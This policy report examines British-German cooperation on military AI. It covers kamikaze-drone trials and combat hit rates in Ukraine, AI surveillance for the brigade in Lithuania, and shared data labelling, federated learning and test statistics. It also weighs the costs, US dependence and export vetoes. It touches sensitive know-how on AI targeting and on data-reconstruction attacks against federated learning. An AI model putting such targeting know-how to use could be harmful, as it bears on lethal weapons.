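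In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the head of the Bundeswehr, said both drones had a more than 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, which he considered good enough to start buying. The Bundeswehr released a video of drones striking a truck-sized target at its Altmark training area, and said every manufacturer taking part had scored direct hits. According to SPARTANAT's *Testing drone swarms* (2025), this was also the first time the Bundeswehr had used reconnaissance drones, command software and strike drones live in one network, with more than ten companies involved. Breuer's figure is hard to assess without knowing how many drones the army launched. If Stark went from no hits in four attempts to nine in ten within about six weeks, it fixed a serious fault, faced an easier test, or both.

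Later tests added difficulties one at a time. In December 2025 the makers set off the Virtus's warhead against armour at a range in Bavaria, dpa reported in *Successful test of German drone weapon "Virtus"* (2025). In April 2026, at Ohrdruf in central Germany, the network attacked both stationary and moving targets. Stark says its systems performed reliably there, and the Planning Office called the results positive, but the office's account doesn't include the number of hits or misses.

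The live-warhead trials of 2026 are the most demanding tests so far on a German range. The drones had to fly to a target, hit it, and set off the warhead correctly. The Virtus passed at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Both must still complete the rest of their qualification, and firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for it. Most of the 4,300 and 2,200 drones in the February plans are therefore not yet on order. A third model, Rheinmetall's FV-014, will go through the process later.

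On 22 November, the German army began its first tactical tests of two kamikaze drones and an AI targeting tool at Rudninkai in Lithuania (The Straits Times, *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania*, 2026). Both drones hit tank targets with inert warheads, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which cited an article in Army Recognition. The Bundeswehr planned to receive its first drones for training before the end of 2026, and the brigade in Lithuania is to receive its drones from 2027.

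### Results at the front in Ukraine

The worst figures for the HX-2 come from combat. The newspaper Die Welt reported that a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded hits in only five of 14 cases, according to a summary in Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. The failures were mostly due to technical problems, such as unstable video and trouble finding the target, and less to Russian air defence. One unit told Die Welt that about 40 per cent of its missions ended in hits or near misses. Almost a fifth of its drones crashed at launch or were lost to jamming or defects in flight, according to the passage quoted by IMI, a German research group critical of the military.

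An internal German presentation from November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained, offers a partial explanation. Some of the drones in Ukraine lacked the AI components for finding a target by camera, navigating on the way and steering in the last phase, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. If this is right, the Ukrainian results are little guide to how well the complete AI works, but they do show that drones without it lost their link to the pilot when jammed near the front.

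Helsing (2026) disputed Bloomberg's report that Ukraine had paused its orders. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, and that the unit which tested it wanted over 1,000 more. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Helsing also said that the drone had reached hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The reported 17 hits out of 17 at Munster support this for test ranges. But in July, Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

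DW's report from a visit near Pokrovsk is consistent with a system that works some of the time. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew gave up. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and filmed the strike. The unit's senior sergeant said the earlier HF-1 had also begun badly but hit more than half of its targets in that area after improvements.

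The Bundeswehr seems to expect a much lower hit rate in war than on the range. It apparently assumes an effective rate of at least 25 per cent in combat, according to a picture caption in hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026). A lower hit rate means an army needs more drones. If each drone has a one in four chance of hitting and the attempts are independent, four drones have a 68 per cent chance of at least one hit, and it takes nine to get above 90 per cent. At Breuer's figure, one would be enough. Nine HX-2s would cost about €560,000 at the price estimated from the contract, which is still cheap compared with a modern tank but substantial compared with a truck.

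### Surveillance for the brigade in Lithuania

Germany is buying an AI surveillance network called Uranos KI (KI is the German abbreviation for AI) for the armoured brigade of 5,000 soldiers it will permanently station in Lithuania by the end of 2027. The brigade has to watch a lot of forest and open country with few people. Uranos collects data from uncrewed ground and air vehicles and processes it to show what is moving where. An analyst might see one marked vehicle on a map instead of watching an hour of film from three drones. The staff then decides how to respond, so Uranos on its own is a tool for surveillance and decision support.

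The Bundeswehr chose to combine parts that companies already sell, according to DSEI Gateway, a defence industry news service that compares the project with Britain's targeting web. It ordered four systems from Airbus and four from Helsing. It will test the two versions in parallel for several years before choosing one for series production, osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System* reports. Under an earlier plan, described in heise online's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr*, the winning system was to reach the brigade as early as 2026. The brigade will instead use trial versions for some time.

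The competition costs more than choosing one supplier at the start. But unlike in the drone trials, the army can count what each system missed if both watch the same ground at the same time.

### AI for the electronic-warfare Eurofighter

The third German project is further from use. Under plans from 2023, Germany is equipping 15 Eurofighters to find and suppress enemy air-defence radars, with sensors from the Swedish company Saab and AI from Helsing. The aircraft are to be ready around 2030.

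An aircraft of this kind picks up radar pulses and has to identify their source. Older equipment compares each signal with a library of known radars, but a modern radar can use software to change its signal, which may then not match anything in the library. A trained model can look for patterns that the changed signal still shares with earlier ones, and suggest the type of radar and a way to jam it. The crew has seconds to act. The quality of the suggestion depends on recordings of foreign radars, which countries guard closely.

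According to Rohde & Schwarz (2023), the German procurement office gave a consortium the contract for the AI software platform of FCAS, a future combat aircraft system planned with France and Spain, in August 2023. The consortium included Helsing and a Rohde & Schwarz subsidiary.

### Overlaps and gaps

The two countries' systems overlap most clearly in Asgard and the German reconnaissance and strike network, which both cover the process from a drone's first sighting of a target to the attack. Both armies want these networks to defend the Baltic states, but they have built separate command software. If a German drone in Lithuania detected a target that only a British gun could reach, soldiers might therefore still have to read out the coordinates over the radio.

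The two countries also share some suppliers. Helsing works on Asgard, the HX-2 and Uranos, and Prus's *Helsing involved in British Army's ASGARD project* describes its role in the British programme as significant. Stark has opened its first factory outside Germany, a 3,700-square-metre site in Swindon, to build the Virtus, according to Militarnyi's *Tested in Ukraine*. A shared supplier makes it easier to connect the two countries' systems, since some of the engineers already know both. But one company's faults could also affect both armies, and Helsing might be in a strong position when the governments meet with industry in early 2027.

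Each country has something the other could use. Britain has access to the Avengers data and has a network it has tested at corps level. Germany has spent a year testing two strike drones and has room for such tests at its Meppen weapons test centre, where the firing range covers about 200 square kilometres. Resilience Media notes that British and other European airspace is largely closed to these tests, which is one reason the companies went to Kenya. If Kyiv agreed, the two countries could train a model on Ukrainian images in Britain and test it in a drone at Meppen.

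A joint project could most usefully start by connecting the networks. The two armies would have to agree on how a system reports a target's position and type, the software's confidence level, and who has confirmed the target. This would cost little compared with a new weapon, and would fit the secure cloud that the Cyber Lighthouse already includes.

Cyber defence is another gap, because none of the large programmes described here has it as its main purpose. All of them rely on networks, and Balfour's warning suggests that the British ones need cyber defence. Software that looks for intruders in both countries' military networks would fit the Cyber Lighthouse better than another drone.

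The two countries could also work on the weaknesses that appeared in Ukraine. Both need software that keeps working despite jamming and cloud, and that can tell a working tank from a wrecked one. They could collect difficult examples from both armies' exercises and test each new version on them. Germany could use the results for its HX-2s and Virtus drones, and Britain for Asgard, without either giving up the system it has already paid for.

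## How can two countries build and test military AI together?

The two governments have not published a method for building or testing AI together. But any joint project faces much the same problems, and engineers have at least partial solutions to most of them.

British and German troops defending the Baltic states could, for example, use software that finds military vehicles in drone video and labels each by type. The governments have not announced such a product. To build one together, they would have to agree on the task, collect and label data, decide who may see classified material, train the model, test it, connect it to both forces' systems, and keep it up to date.

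### Agreeing on the task

The two armies would need to describe the software's task in more detail than first seems necessary. A British staff officer might want it to mark every vehicle on a road, to show how busy the road is, while a German drone crew might want it to mark only tanks, with few false alarms. The armies would also have to agree on how high the drone flies, which cameras it carries, which seasons it works in, and what counts as a mistake. If the software marks a tank as an armoured carrier, one army might record a success and the other a failure.

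A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, requires British teams to define this domain and to describe in their requirements what the training and test data should look like.

This matters more for a trained model than for ordinary software, where an engineer can usually trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A trained model instead has a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples, so the evidence that it does its job has to come from the examples and the tests.

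The usual remedy is to start with a narrow task and widen it later. The first version might cover only tracked armoured vehicles, filmed from 50 to 150 metres over Baltic forest and farmland between April and October. The second version could add snow.

The two countries should also discuss ownership in the same early talks. Under JSP 936, contracts should make clear who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests, and British teams should check whether foreign export controls would stop them from changing or using the product. If a German company owned the test images, for example, the British Army might be unable to try a competitor's software on them.

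### Collecting and labelling the data

Both armies have drone video, but this kind of model can learn from it only after someone has drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled its type. The labels in two archives will rarely match.

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, met this problem when they combined five collections of drone images (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*). Other scientists had made one of the collections for tracking, and had labelled only one vehicle in each sequence. A model trained on those labels unchanged would have learned to treat most vehicles as background. The team used software to propose boxes around the unlabelled vehicles, then corrected them by hand.

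Boxes in the wrong place also harm training. The same team tried several programs that turn colour photographs into artificial infrared images, and one sometimes moved the vehicles while the boxes stayed where they were. Training on its images lowered the detector's score by 4.5 points, probably because of the misplaced boxes.

A common labelling guide would prevent some of this. British and German staff could also label the same few hundred images separately and compare the results. If they disagree on how to label a half-hidden vehicle, for example, they can change the guide before labelling the rest.

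JSP 936 also requires British teams to keep three sets of data separate. They train the model on the first set, and the developers use the second to check whether it has learned enough. A separate team tests the finished model on the third, the verification data. In a joint project, each country could keep a set of verification images that the other's developers never see, which would make it hard for a company to tune its product to the verification test.

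### Why accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions

Each country would gain most from data that it cannot easily collect itself, because a model that works well on familiar footage can do badly elsewhere. To measure this drop in performance, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on infrared images from three collections, mostly filmed from 80 to 120 metres, and tested it on two others.

The measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the software finds more of the vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately, so a score of 50 does not mean that the software finds half the vehicles.

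| Training images | Familiar footage | New footage, similar viewpoint | New footage from 5 to 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original infrared images only | 63.3 | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| With artificial infrared images of the new setting | about 63 | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| With real infrared images of the new setting | 63.8 | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The score fell by a fifth on footage that looked broadly similar, and by three fifths when the drone flew much lower with another camera. A vehicle that is a small patch on the road from 100 metres up looks large from 10 metres, and its side may be visible. Infrared images also vary because a tank's engine is hot just after driving but not after standing overnight. A road can look brighter or darker than the vehicles on it, depending on the weather and the time of day.

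Real images of the new setting helped most. Just over a thousand of them doubled the score for low flights without lowering the score on familiar footage. If most British footage came from exercises in Kenya, a thousand labelled German images from a Lithuanian forest might help the British Army more than many extra hours of its own footage.

Artificial images recovered part of the loss. The researchers made them from colour photographs of the new setting, so they needed no infrared recordings from there. The best combination for low flights reached 41.6, more than ten points below the result with real images. The study used research datasets with a single category, "vehicle", so it did not test the added difficulty of telling a tank from a lorry.

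In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University tried instead to reduce the labelling work. They adapted detectors to new regions using less detailed labels, and these detectors performed 4 to 23 per cent better than those trained only on the original region.

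Camouflage is a harder case because the enemy chooses it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes how another TNO team trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, including the Leopard 2 tank. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most.

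The team then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, which brought the score back to 69.9. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. These were close-up photographs taken from the ground, where the vehicles were still easy to see and the software mainly confused one type with another. The scores don't predict how well the software would work on a drone at 100 metres, where each vehicle covers far fewer pixels. An enemy who discovers which camouflage nets work will also use more of them, so training on last year's camouflage images may not be enough.

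### Settling who may see classified material

Drone footage of a well-known tank can still be secret because it shows how sharp the drone's camera is, where the drone flew, and what the army was watching.

Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and combining many recordings can raise its classification further. A few top-secret clips among thousands of ordinary ones could therefore make the whole model top secret, and too sensitive for the soldiers who need it. The simplest remedy is to sort the recordings before training and leave those clips out. If the clips are valuable, the countries could train a second, restricted version that includes them.

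NATO's experience suggests that permission to share information may take longer to arrange than the technology. Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* (2025) reported that the alliance had the equipment for a cloud serving a joint training centre in Poland, and that the last obstacle was information-sharing policy. Tom Goffus, a NATO assistant secretary general, hoped to have the cloud working in January 2026. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) called the compliance burden "incredibly high" and noted that allies disagree on what makes a cloud "sovereign".

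Two countries have fewer rules to reconcile than a whole alliance, but they still need to decide who may release which data. It would help to decide this when a drone records video, and to attach a note saying which country may use the video and for what purpose. Otherwise, nobody may remember years later why a clip was secret.

### Pooling the data or sharing the model

Once the countries know what they may share, they can train the model in two main ways. They can put their data in one place, such as the secure cloud planned under the Cyber Lighthouse. Or they can use federated learning, in which each country keeps its own data and they exchange copies of the model.

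Pooling is simpler. British and German engineers upload their video, train one model on all of it, and can look at any image that causes trouble. But each country shows the other everything it uploads, and an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal both countries' recordings at once. Both countries also have to pay for a network that their security authorities accept, and for moving and storing large amounts of video.

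Federated learning works in rounds:

1. A server sends the same model to Britain and Germany.
2. Each country trains its copy on its own images, on its own computers.
3. Each sends back the model's adjusted numbers, called weights, but no images.
4. The server averages the two sets of weights and sends out the result for the next round.

*Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, used federated learning to build a prototype language model. They put their rules for managing data and transferring weights into a single memorandum of understanding, which Britain and Germany could copy. They also had to prepare their data in a common format, so federated learning does not remove the need to label data. However, all three laboratories belong to one country, and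 the announcement does not say that the pilot used classified data.

Federated learning can be only slightly less accurate than training on pooled data. Sherpa.ai, a company that sells a federated learning platform, tested the method on drone images of soldiers, tanks, artillery and other military targets in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026). It divided the images among four simulated drones. With its best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, a drone that learned alone scored 0.467 on average, federated training reached 0.714, and pooled training reached 0.732. Federated learning achieved about 93 per cent of the gain from pooling. It did less well on radars, scoring 0.603 against 0.681 for pooled training. The scoring is more lenient than TNO's, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

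Sherpa.ai has a commercial interest in this result, and the test was fairly easy because all four sets came from the same collection, with the targets in different proportions. British and German footage would also differ in cameras, flight heights and labelling habits, which could widen the gap to pooled training.

Federated learning can also leak the images used for training. The weights change in response to those images, so an attacker who sees the change can try to reconstruct them by adjusting a made-up picture until it would have produced the same change. Researchers disagree on how well this works. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked three object detectors. All three resisted under normal training, but one became vulnerable when the participants used a different training setting. The team assumed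 a server that follows the rules and only looks at what it receives. Most of the team work for Scaleout, which specialises in federated learning, as Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* notes.

By contrast, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 by observing one exchange. They attacked a form of federated learning that shares the result of each small training step. In Sherpa.ai's test, each drone went through its images ten times before sending anything, which generally makes reconstruction harder. The two countries would have to try such attacks on the detector and settings they chose before trusting them with secret video.

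With only two participants, averaging does not hide either country's weights, because Germany can calculate Britain's from the average and its own, and Britain can do the same. Federated learning would mainly keep the raw images away from outsiders and limit what the partner sees, but the partner's access would still carry some risk. The finished model may also have memorised some of its training data, a problem the American laboratories are still working on.

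British engineers cannot open the German images to find out why the model confuses tanks with harvesters, so they can miss mislabelled images and images that someone has altered to mislead the model.

Even a modest risk of revealing sensitive data can end a joint project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority warned that the model's weights might reveal sensitive information, and the project was not extended. A military security authority could well be stricter, so a UK-German project should involve it before training begins.

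For the vehicle software, a mixture of pooling and federated training seems best. The armies could pool ordinary exercise footage, which is fairly easy to clear for release, and use federated training for the most sensitive recordings if the gain in accuracy justifies the effort. Where links are poor, they could communicate less often. In *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing*, an earlier defence research paper from DAIS, the partners instead send a description of their data, which a server uses to generate artificial examples for training.

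### What 150 trials can prove

Suppose a trial is one drone flight past a site with a tank. The software fails if it has not marked the tank by the end of the flight. Britain runs 150 trials and sees no failures.

The software may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were 2 per cent, the chance of 150 successes in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 2 per cent.

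For any number of trials *n* without a failure, the limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If Germany also runs 150 trials without a failure, the two countries have 300 between them, and the limit falls to about 1 per cent, half what either could establish from its own 150 trials. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

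One failure in 300 trials, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. Small trials prove much less than they seem to. The HX-2 hit its target in all 17 attacks at Munster, but that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 16 per cent, even under the conditions of that trial.

The countries can combine their trials only if they tested the same version of the software, with the same protocol and under the same conditions. Suppose Britain flew 150 trials in summer over open fields, and Germany flew 150 in winter over snowy woods. Software that never failed in summer but failed 2 per cent of the time in snow would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. The 1 per cent limit on the failure rate would then apply only to an even mix of both settings. A commander in a Lithuanian winter could rely only on the 150 German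 trials, which support a limit of 2 per cent.

The test protocol can affect results as much as the weather can. If British testers gave the software one pass over the target and German testers gave it three, their success rates would not be comparable. The two teams should also agree beforehand what makes a trial void, such as a flat battery. Otherwise, testers could leave out an embarrassing failure by declaring the trial void afterwards.

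The trials must also be independent. At 30 frames a second, five seconds of video contain 150 frames, but they show nearly the same scene and amount to little more than one trial. Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one collection because neighbouring frames differed so little. Both countries would have to count flights or separate scenes as trials, not frames, and include different vehicles, places and times of day.

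The limit required depends on how the software is used. Under JSP 936, the confidence that a team demonstrates must match the risk if the software fails. A failure rate of 2 per cent may be acceptable if an analyst watches the same video, but not if the software guides a drone that has lost its radio link. The armies also need a separate test for false alarms, because a program that marked every object as a tank would pass a test that counted only missed tanks.

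### Connecting and updating the software

A model that passes on a test computer can behave differently in a vehicle or a drone. The video may arrive compressed, and engineers may have to shrink the model to fit a small chip. Sherpa.ai's models, for example, handled about 100 images a second, but they were running on a workstation. JSP 936 requires British teams to analyse any differences between the test environment and the final system, including when they move AI from one system to another.

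The British and German command systems also need a common message format. NATO holds regular events to work on such connections. At one in Istanbul in May 2026, engineers, officers and companies worked on AI and data sharing, according to the alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA, 2026). The two countries need to check the content of the messages too. If the software labels an object "tank, 90 per cent", it should be right in about nine out of ten such cases, in both armies' footage. Otherwise, a German officer might give a British report more weight than it deserves.

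Under JSP 936, British teams must test both the new and the existing behaviour of the model after each update. If developers retrain it on snowy scenes, it may get better in winter but worse in summer, because retraining changes numbers the model already uses. The 300 trials covered only the old version, so they don't show how the updated model performs.

Flying 300 trials for every monthly update would mean 3,600 flights a year. The armies can avoid most of these by keeping a library of recorded scenes and running each new version on it, which may take only hours. They would then fly fewer trials, to check what recordings can't show, such as the effect of a new camera. They could agree in advance, for example, that a retrained model or a new sensor needs flights but a corrected menu doesn't. They also need to add new scenes to the library, or the developers will gradually fit the model to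 the old ones.

Both countries would ideally install updates at the same time. If Britain changes versions in March and Germany in June, their results between those dates will come from different versions of the software. Soldiers in both armies should also record what the software misses in service, since those cases show where conditions no longer match the training data.

### Could one country accept the other's tests?

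JSP 936 allows Britain to use foreign AI, but a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The ministry must have as much confidence in outside software as in its own, and if the evidence falls short, British teams may have to do more checks. A German test report could therefore count in Britain if it included the software version, the test conditions, the number of trials and every failure, but a certificate showing only a pass would not be enough.

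Britain does not yet meet its own standard everywhere. In the cover note of 2024, the ministry called the rules in many respects an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to prove their claims. The second part of the rules, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page of an online guide made with the British defence laboratory Dstl. German officials would need access to the toolkit to understand how their partners had rated a system.

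The German counterpart is the qualification process that the strike drones are still going through. Public accounts of their live-warhead trials do not give the number of flights, so outsiders cannot calculate a limit like the one above. A hit depends on the pilot, the motor and the warhead as well as the recognition software, so to use German results for the software alone, British assessors would need records of what it marked on each flight, and when.

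NATO could supply a common basis. The UK Ministry of Defence says Britain's principles for military AI are closely aligned with NATO's. In November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate could show that a developer had followed a sound process, but the two armies would still need to exchange test results to learn how well the software finds tanks under wet branches.

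A separate agreement between the two governments might help with test methods. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports that they will cooperate on research, testing and international standards for the safety of advanced AI. That work concerns powerful AI systems in general, so it would not produce a test protocol for drone video, but it could bring together people who know how to design one.

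The two armies could build trust gradually by writing a shared protocol, watching each other's trials, and repeating a sample of them. If Germany reran 30 of the 150 British trials and got similar results, it would have a good reason to accept the other 120. This would cost much less than repeating all 150, and if the results differed, the armies would learn early that the protocol was unclear.

In their assessment for China Military Online, Jia and Zheng doubt not only common testing standards but also whether the partners can establish "trusted application mechanisms". They describe sharing classified data between different systems and making equipment interoperable as unsolved problems too. They give no evidence specific to the UK and Germany, but these are real obstacles.

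The armies can work around the problem of classified data, though imperfectly, by leaving out the most secret recordings or training on them at home. Different test standards are harder to work around, because no calculation can combine the results of incompatible trials. However, the two sides can agree on a common test protocol without new technology and before they have chosen a product. They could present a draft when they meet industry in early 2027, so that companies know from the start what they will have to prove.

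## What do the two countries stand to gain, and what could stop them?

Britain and Germany would gain most from sharing data, test results and a common message format. The savings are less certain, and both militaries would still depend on American suppliers for much of the underlying technology. The partnership's record is also a reason for some caution. After two years, ministers are still consulting industry about the joint strike weapon, and Germany has not decided whether to join Britain's fighter project.

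### Would a joint project be cheaper?

The usual case for joint development is that two countries pay for one design instead of two. According to a rule of thumb in defence economics, the total cost of a joint project is the cost of a national one multiplied by the square root of the number of partners. If a national project costs 100, two partners pay about 141 together, or 71 each.

| Partners | Total cost | Cost per partner |
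|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 71 |
| 3 | 173 | 58 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 |

If a national project costs 100, a joint one costs 141. The extra 41 pays for joint committees, meeting two countries' requirements, and giving work to firms because of their nationality rather than their price. Whether the joint project saves money also depends on what each country would otherwise have done. Two national projects would cost 200, so a joint one saves 59. But if Germany would have gone without the system, the two countries together spend 141 instead of 100.

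The British defence economist Keith Hartley did much to popularise the rule, which is based on experience with European military aircraft rather than on a theory of why costs should grow with the square root in particular. The Eurofighter fits the general idea, since Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain divided the work among their own companies and each set up its own final assembly line.

The rule is difficult to test because no country built the Eurofighter alone. The closest comparison is the Rafale, which France developed by itself after leaving the Eurofighter talks in 1985, but it is a different aircraft and also has to fly from a carrier. For two partners, a flat surcharge of 40 per cent would fit about as well as a square root, because the square root of two is about 1.4.

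The rule also does not account for projects that collapse. Germany and France began the FCAS combat aircraft programme in 2017, and its central project, a joint fighter, failed in June 2026 after Dassault and Airbus had disputed leadership and shares of the work for years, according to Linnemann's *Schweden oder Briten* (2026). If a failed joint project leaves nothing usable after each partner has paid its 71, and each must then spend 100 on its own, joining is cheaper on average only if the chance of failure is below 29 per cent.

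For software, the saving depends partly on whether the two countries accept each other's tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a national program for recognising vehicles costs 100, with 40 for collecting and labelling images, 20 for training, 20 for testing, and 20 for connecting it to the army's command system. Two partners need only one set of images and one training run, but they have two command systems to connect. If they accept each other's tests, the total is 120, or 60 each. If both repeat every test, it is 140, almost exactly the figure under the square-root rule. Meetings and disputes would add to either total.

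Countries that develop an aircraft together also save on production, because a longer run lowers the price of each aircraft. Software offers no such saving, since another copy costs almost nothing anyway. But software needs updates for years after delivery, and the two countries would share the cost of each update and have to agree on it.

### A larger market for European companies

Both governments want the partnership to create jobs. When they announced the strike weapon's range in May 2025, the UK government's *New 2000 km deep precision strike weapon* called defence an "engine for growth".

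A second customer is attractive to software companies because most of their costs come before the first sale. If a program costs €50 million to develop, five armies could pay €10 million each instead of one army paying for all of it. A company with five customers also hears about more faults in its software.

Defence trade between the two countries has so far mostly involved factories and finished weapons. Rheinmetall announced a gun barrel factory in Telford under the Trinity House Agreement, as Langford notes, and Stark builds drones in Swindon. In the other direction, Germany is buying a British torpedo. These deals show that each country will accept the other's defence companies, but not that the two ministries can write a joint requirement. Without one, a company has to win two competitions and then maintain two versions of its product.

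### Forces that can fight together

Interoperability is the best-supported motive, because both armies already help defend the Baltic states. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, and Britain leads NATO's multinational battlegroup in Estonia.

Xinhua reported that on 2 November Pistorius named interoperability as a benefit of buying missiles, artillery and bridges together. Two armies that own the same model of bridge can drive over each other's. Buying the same software doesn't guarantee interoperability, because two copies of a program may not work together if one is a year out of date. Armies with different programs can still exchange targets if they agree on a message format.

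The two countries would therefore need only a small part of a joint project to get this benefit. But Latvia lies between Estonia and Lithuania, and Canada leads the NATO force there. The format would have to follow NATO standards, because the force in Latvia could not use one that only British and German systems could read.

### Less reliance on the United States

Both forces, and NATO itself, have bought American cloud and data-analysis products:

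| Buyer | US company | Date | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Ministry of Defence | Palantir | December 2022 | Data-analysis software, £75 million |
| NATO | Palantir | March 2025 | Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and select targets |
| BWI, the Bundeswehr's IT company | Google Cloud | May 2025 | A cloud for BWI's own data centres |
| British Ministry of Defence | Google Cloud | September 2025 | A cloud for secret information, £400 million |
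| British Ministry of Defence | Palantir | December 2025 | Data-analysis software, about £240 million |

The ministry awarded the last of these contracts without a competition. A few months earlier, Palantir had announced plans to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain.

Dependence on an ally is a risk if the ally changes its policy. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while Ukraine was fighting Russia. American law also allows the authorities to demand data that American companies control abroad. BWI's cloud is "air-gapped" (not connected to the public internet), so Google should have no access to the German data, though BWI still needs Google's updates.

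A joint project could replace some of the programs that run on these clouds. If the two armies built their own vehicle-recognition model, they would own the images and the trained weights, and no foreign company could withdraw them. They could also write software that sorts reports and proposes targets, which would overlap with what Palantir sells. The Bundeswehr has developed the command software for its drone network, and Asgard's command software comes from a Danish company.

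A project of this size could not end the two countries' other dependencies. They would probably still train their models on American chips, and they could not build a replacement for Google's cloud in a few years. As a more modest precaution, they could design the software to run on more than one company's cloud, which is fairly cheap if done at the start but expensive to add later.

Britain in particular doesn't seem to be trying to break away from the United States. Its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce began working with the Pentagon on AI in September 2026, two months before the Berlin announcement. At the NATO summit in July, Keir Starmer called for "a stronger, more European NATO", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *$50bn boost for European deep precision strike capabilities* (2026). That means a larger European share within the alliance, which is compatible with buying American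 software.

### Britain's ties with Europe after Brexit

Defence is one of the easier areas for Britain to repair relations with its neighbours. Sprenger (2024), in *Germany, UK to sign pact on long-range weapons, sweeping defense ties*, called the Trinity House Agreement a comprehensive reboot of a relationship that had lacked structure since Britain left the European Union. Before Burnham's visit to Berlin in October 2026, the British government again linked closer cooperation to resetting relations with Europe (Prime Minister's Office, *UK and Germany launch joint-partnership to counter sabotage and cyber attacks*, 2026).

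Britain has made faster progress with individual European countries than with the EU. By February 2026 the Labour government had new treaties with France and Germany. But the strategic partnership statement from the EU-UK summit of May 2025 was largely a list of international issues on which the two sides already agreed, according to the Centre for European Reform's paper *EU-UK relations* (2026).

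An AI project would give British and German officials, officers and engineers a reason to meet regularly, which is useful even if the first programme disappoints. But Germany cannot open EU programmes to Britain on its own.

### Rival companies and the Industrial Tech Corridor

FCAS failed partly because two large companies each wanted to lead. The companies in military AI are smaller, but the same problem could arise. Germany has Helsing and Stark, while the British defence ministry named 26 firms for its decision-support contract alone. If the joint project chose a single supplier, one government would probably have to explain to its parliament why the money was going abroad.

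The governments could reduce this problem by jointly owning the data, the tests and the message format, and letting companies from both countries compete to supply the programs. A company that lost one round could compete again in the next, rather than waiting decades as it might after losing a fighter contract. However, the ministries would need enough engineers of their own to run the tests and manage the format.

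The Industrial Tech Corridor, which Burnham and Merz agreed on 8 October 2026, gives the two governments another channel to industry. They planned to invite "selected primes" to its first round table, according to the joint statement published by the Prime Minister's Office.

The corridor does not clearly cover defence. The leaders set its initial focus as "AI and high-value industrial applications", which could include military uses but does not mention them. "Prime" is a common term for the main contractor on a defence project, so arms companies may well be among the guests. But Burnham and Merz named defence in the passage on space, and would probably have named it here too if they had intended a defence scheme.

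Defence companies could still benefit indirectly. A program that finds faulty welds in car bodies could inspect the hull of an armoured vehicle if it were trained on new images. The passage on the corridor contains no budget, and a firm that meets a customer there would still have to win a military contract separately.

### German vetoes on exports

A country that supplies parts for a joint weapon can usually block its sale to others, and Germany has done this to Britain. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with Britain on buying 48 Eurofighters. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Germany stopped arms exports to the kingdom and held up the sale until January 2024. Germany also blocked the sale of Eurofighters to Turkey until July 2025. Three months later Britain signed a contract worth about £8 billion to sell Turkey 20 of the aircraft.

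The German government vetoed sales partly because of the war in Yemen. But British companies learned that using a German part could block a sale for more than five years.

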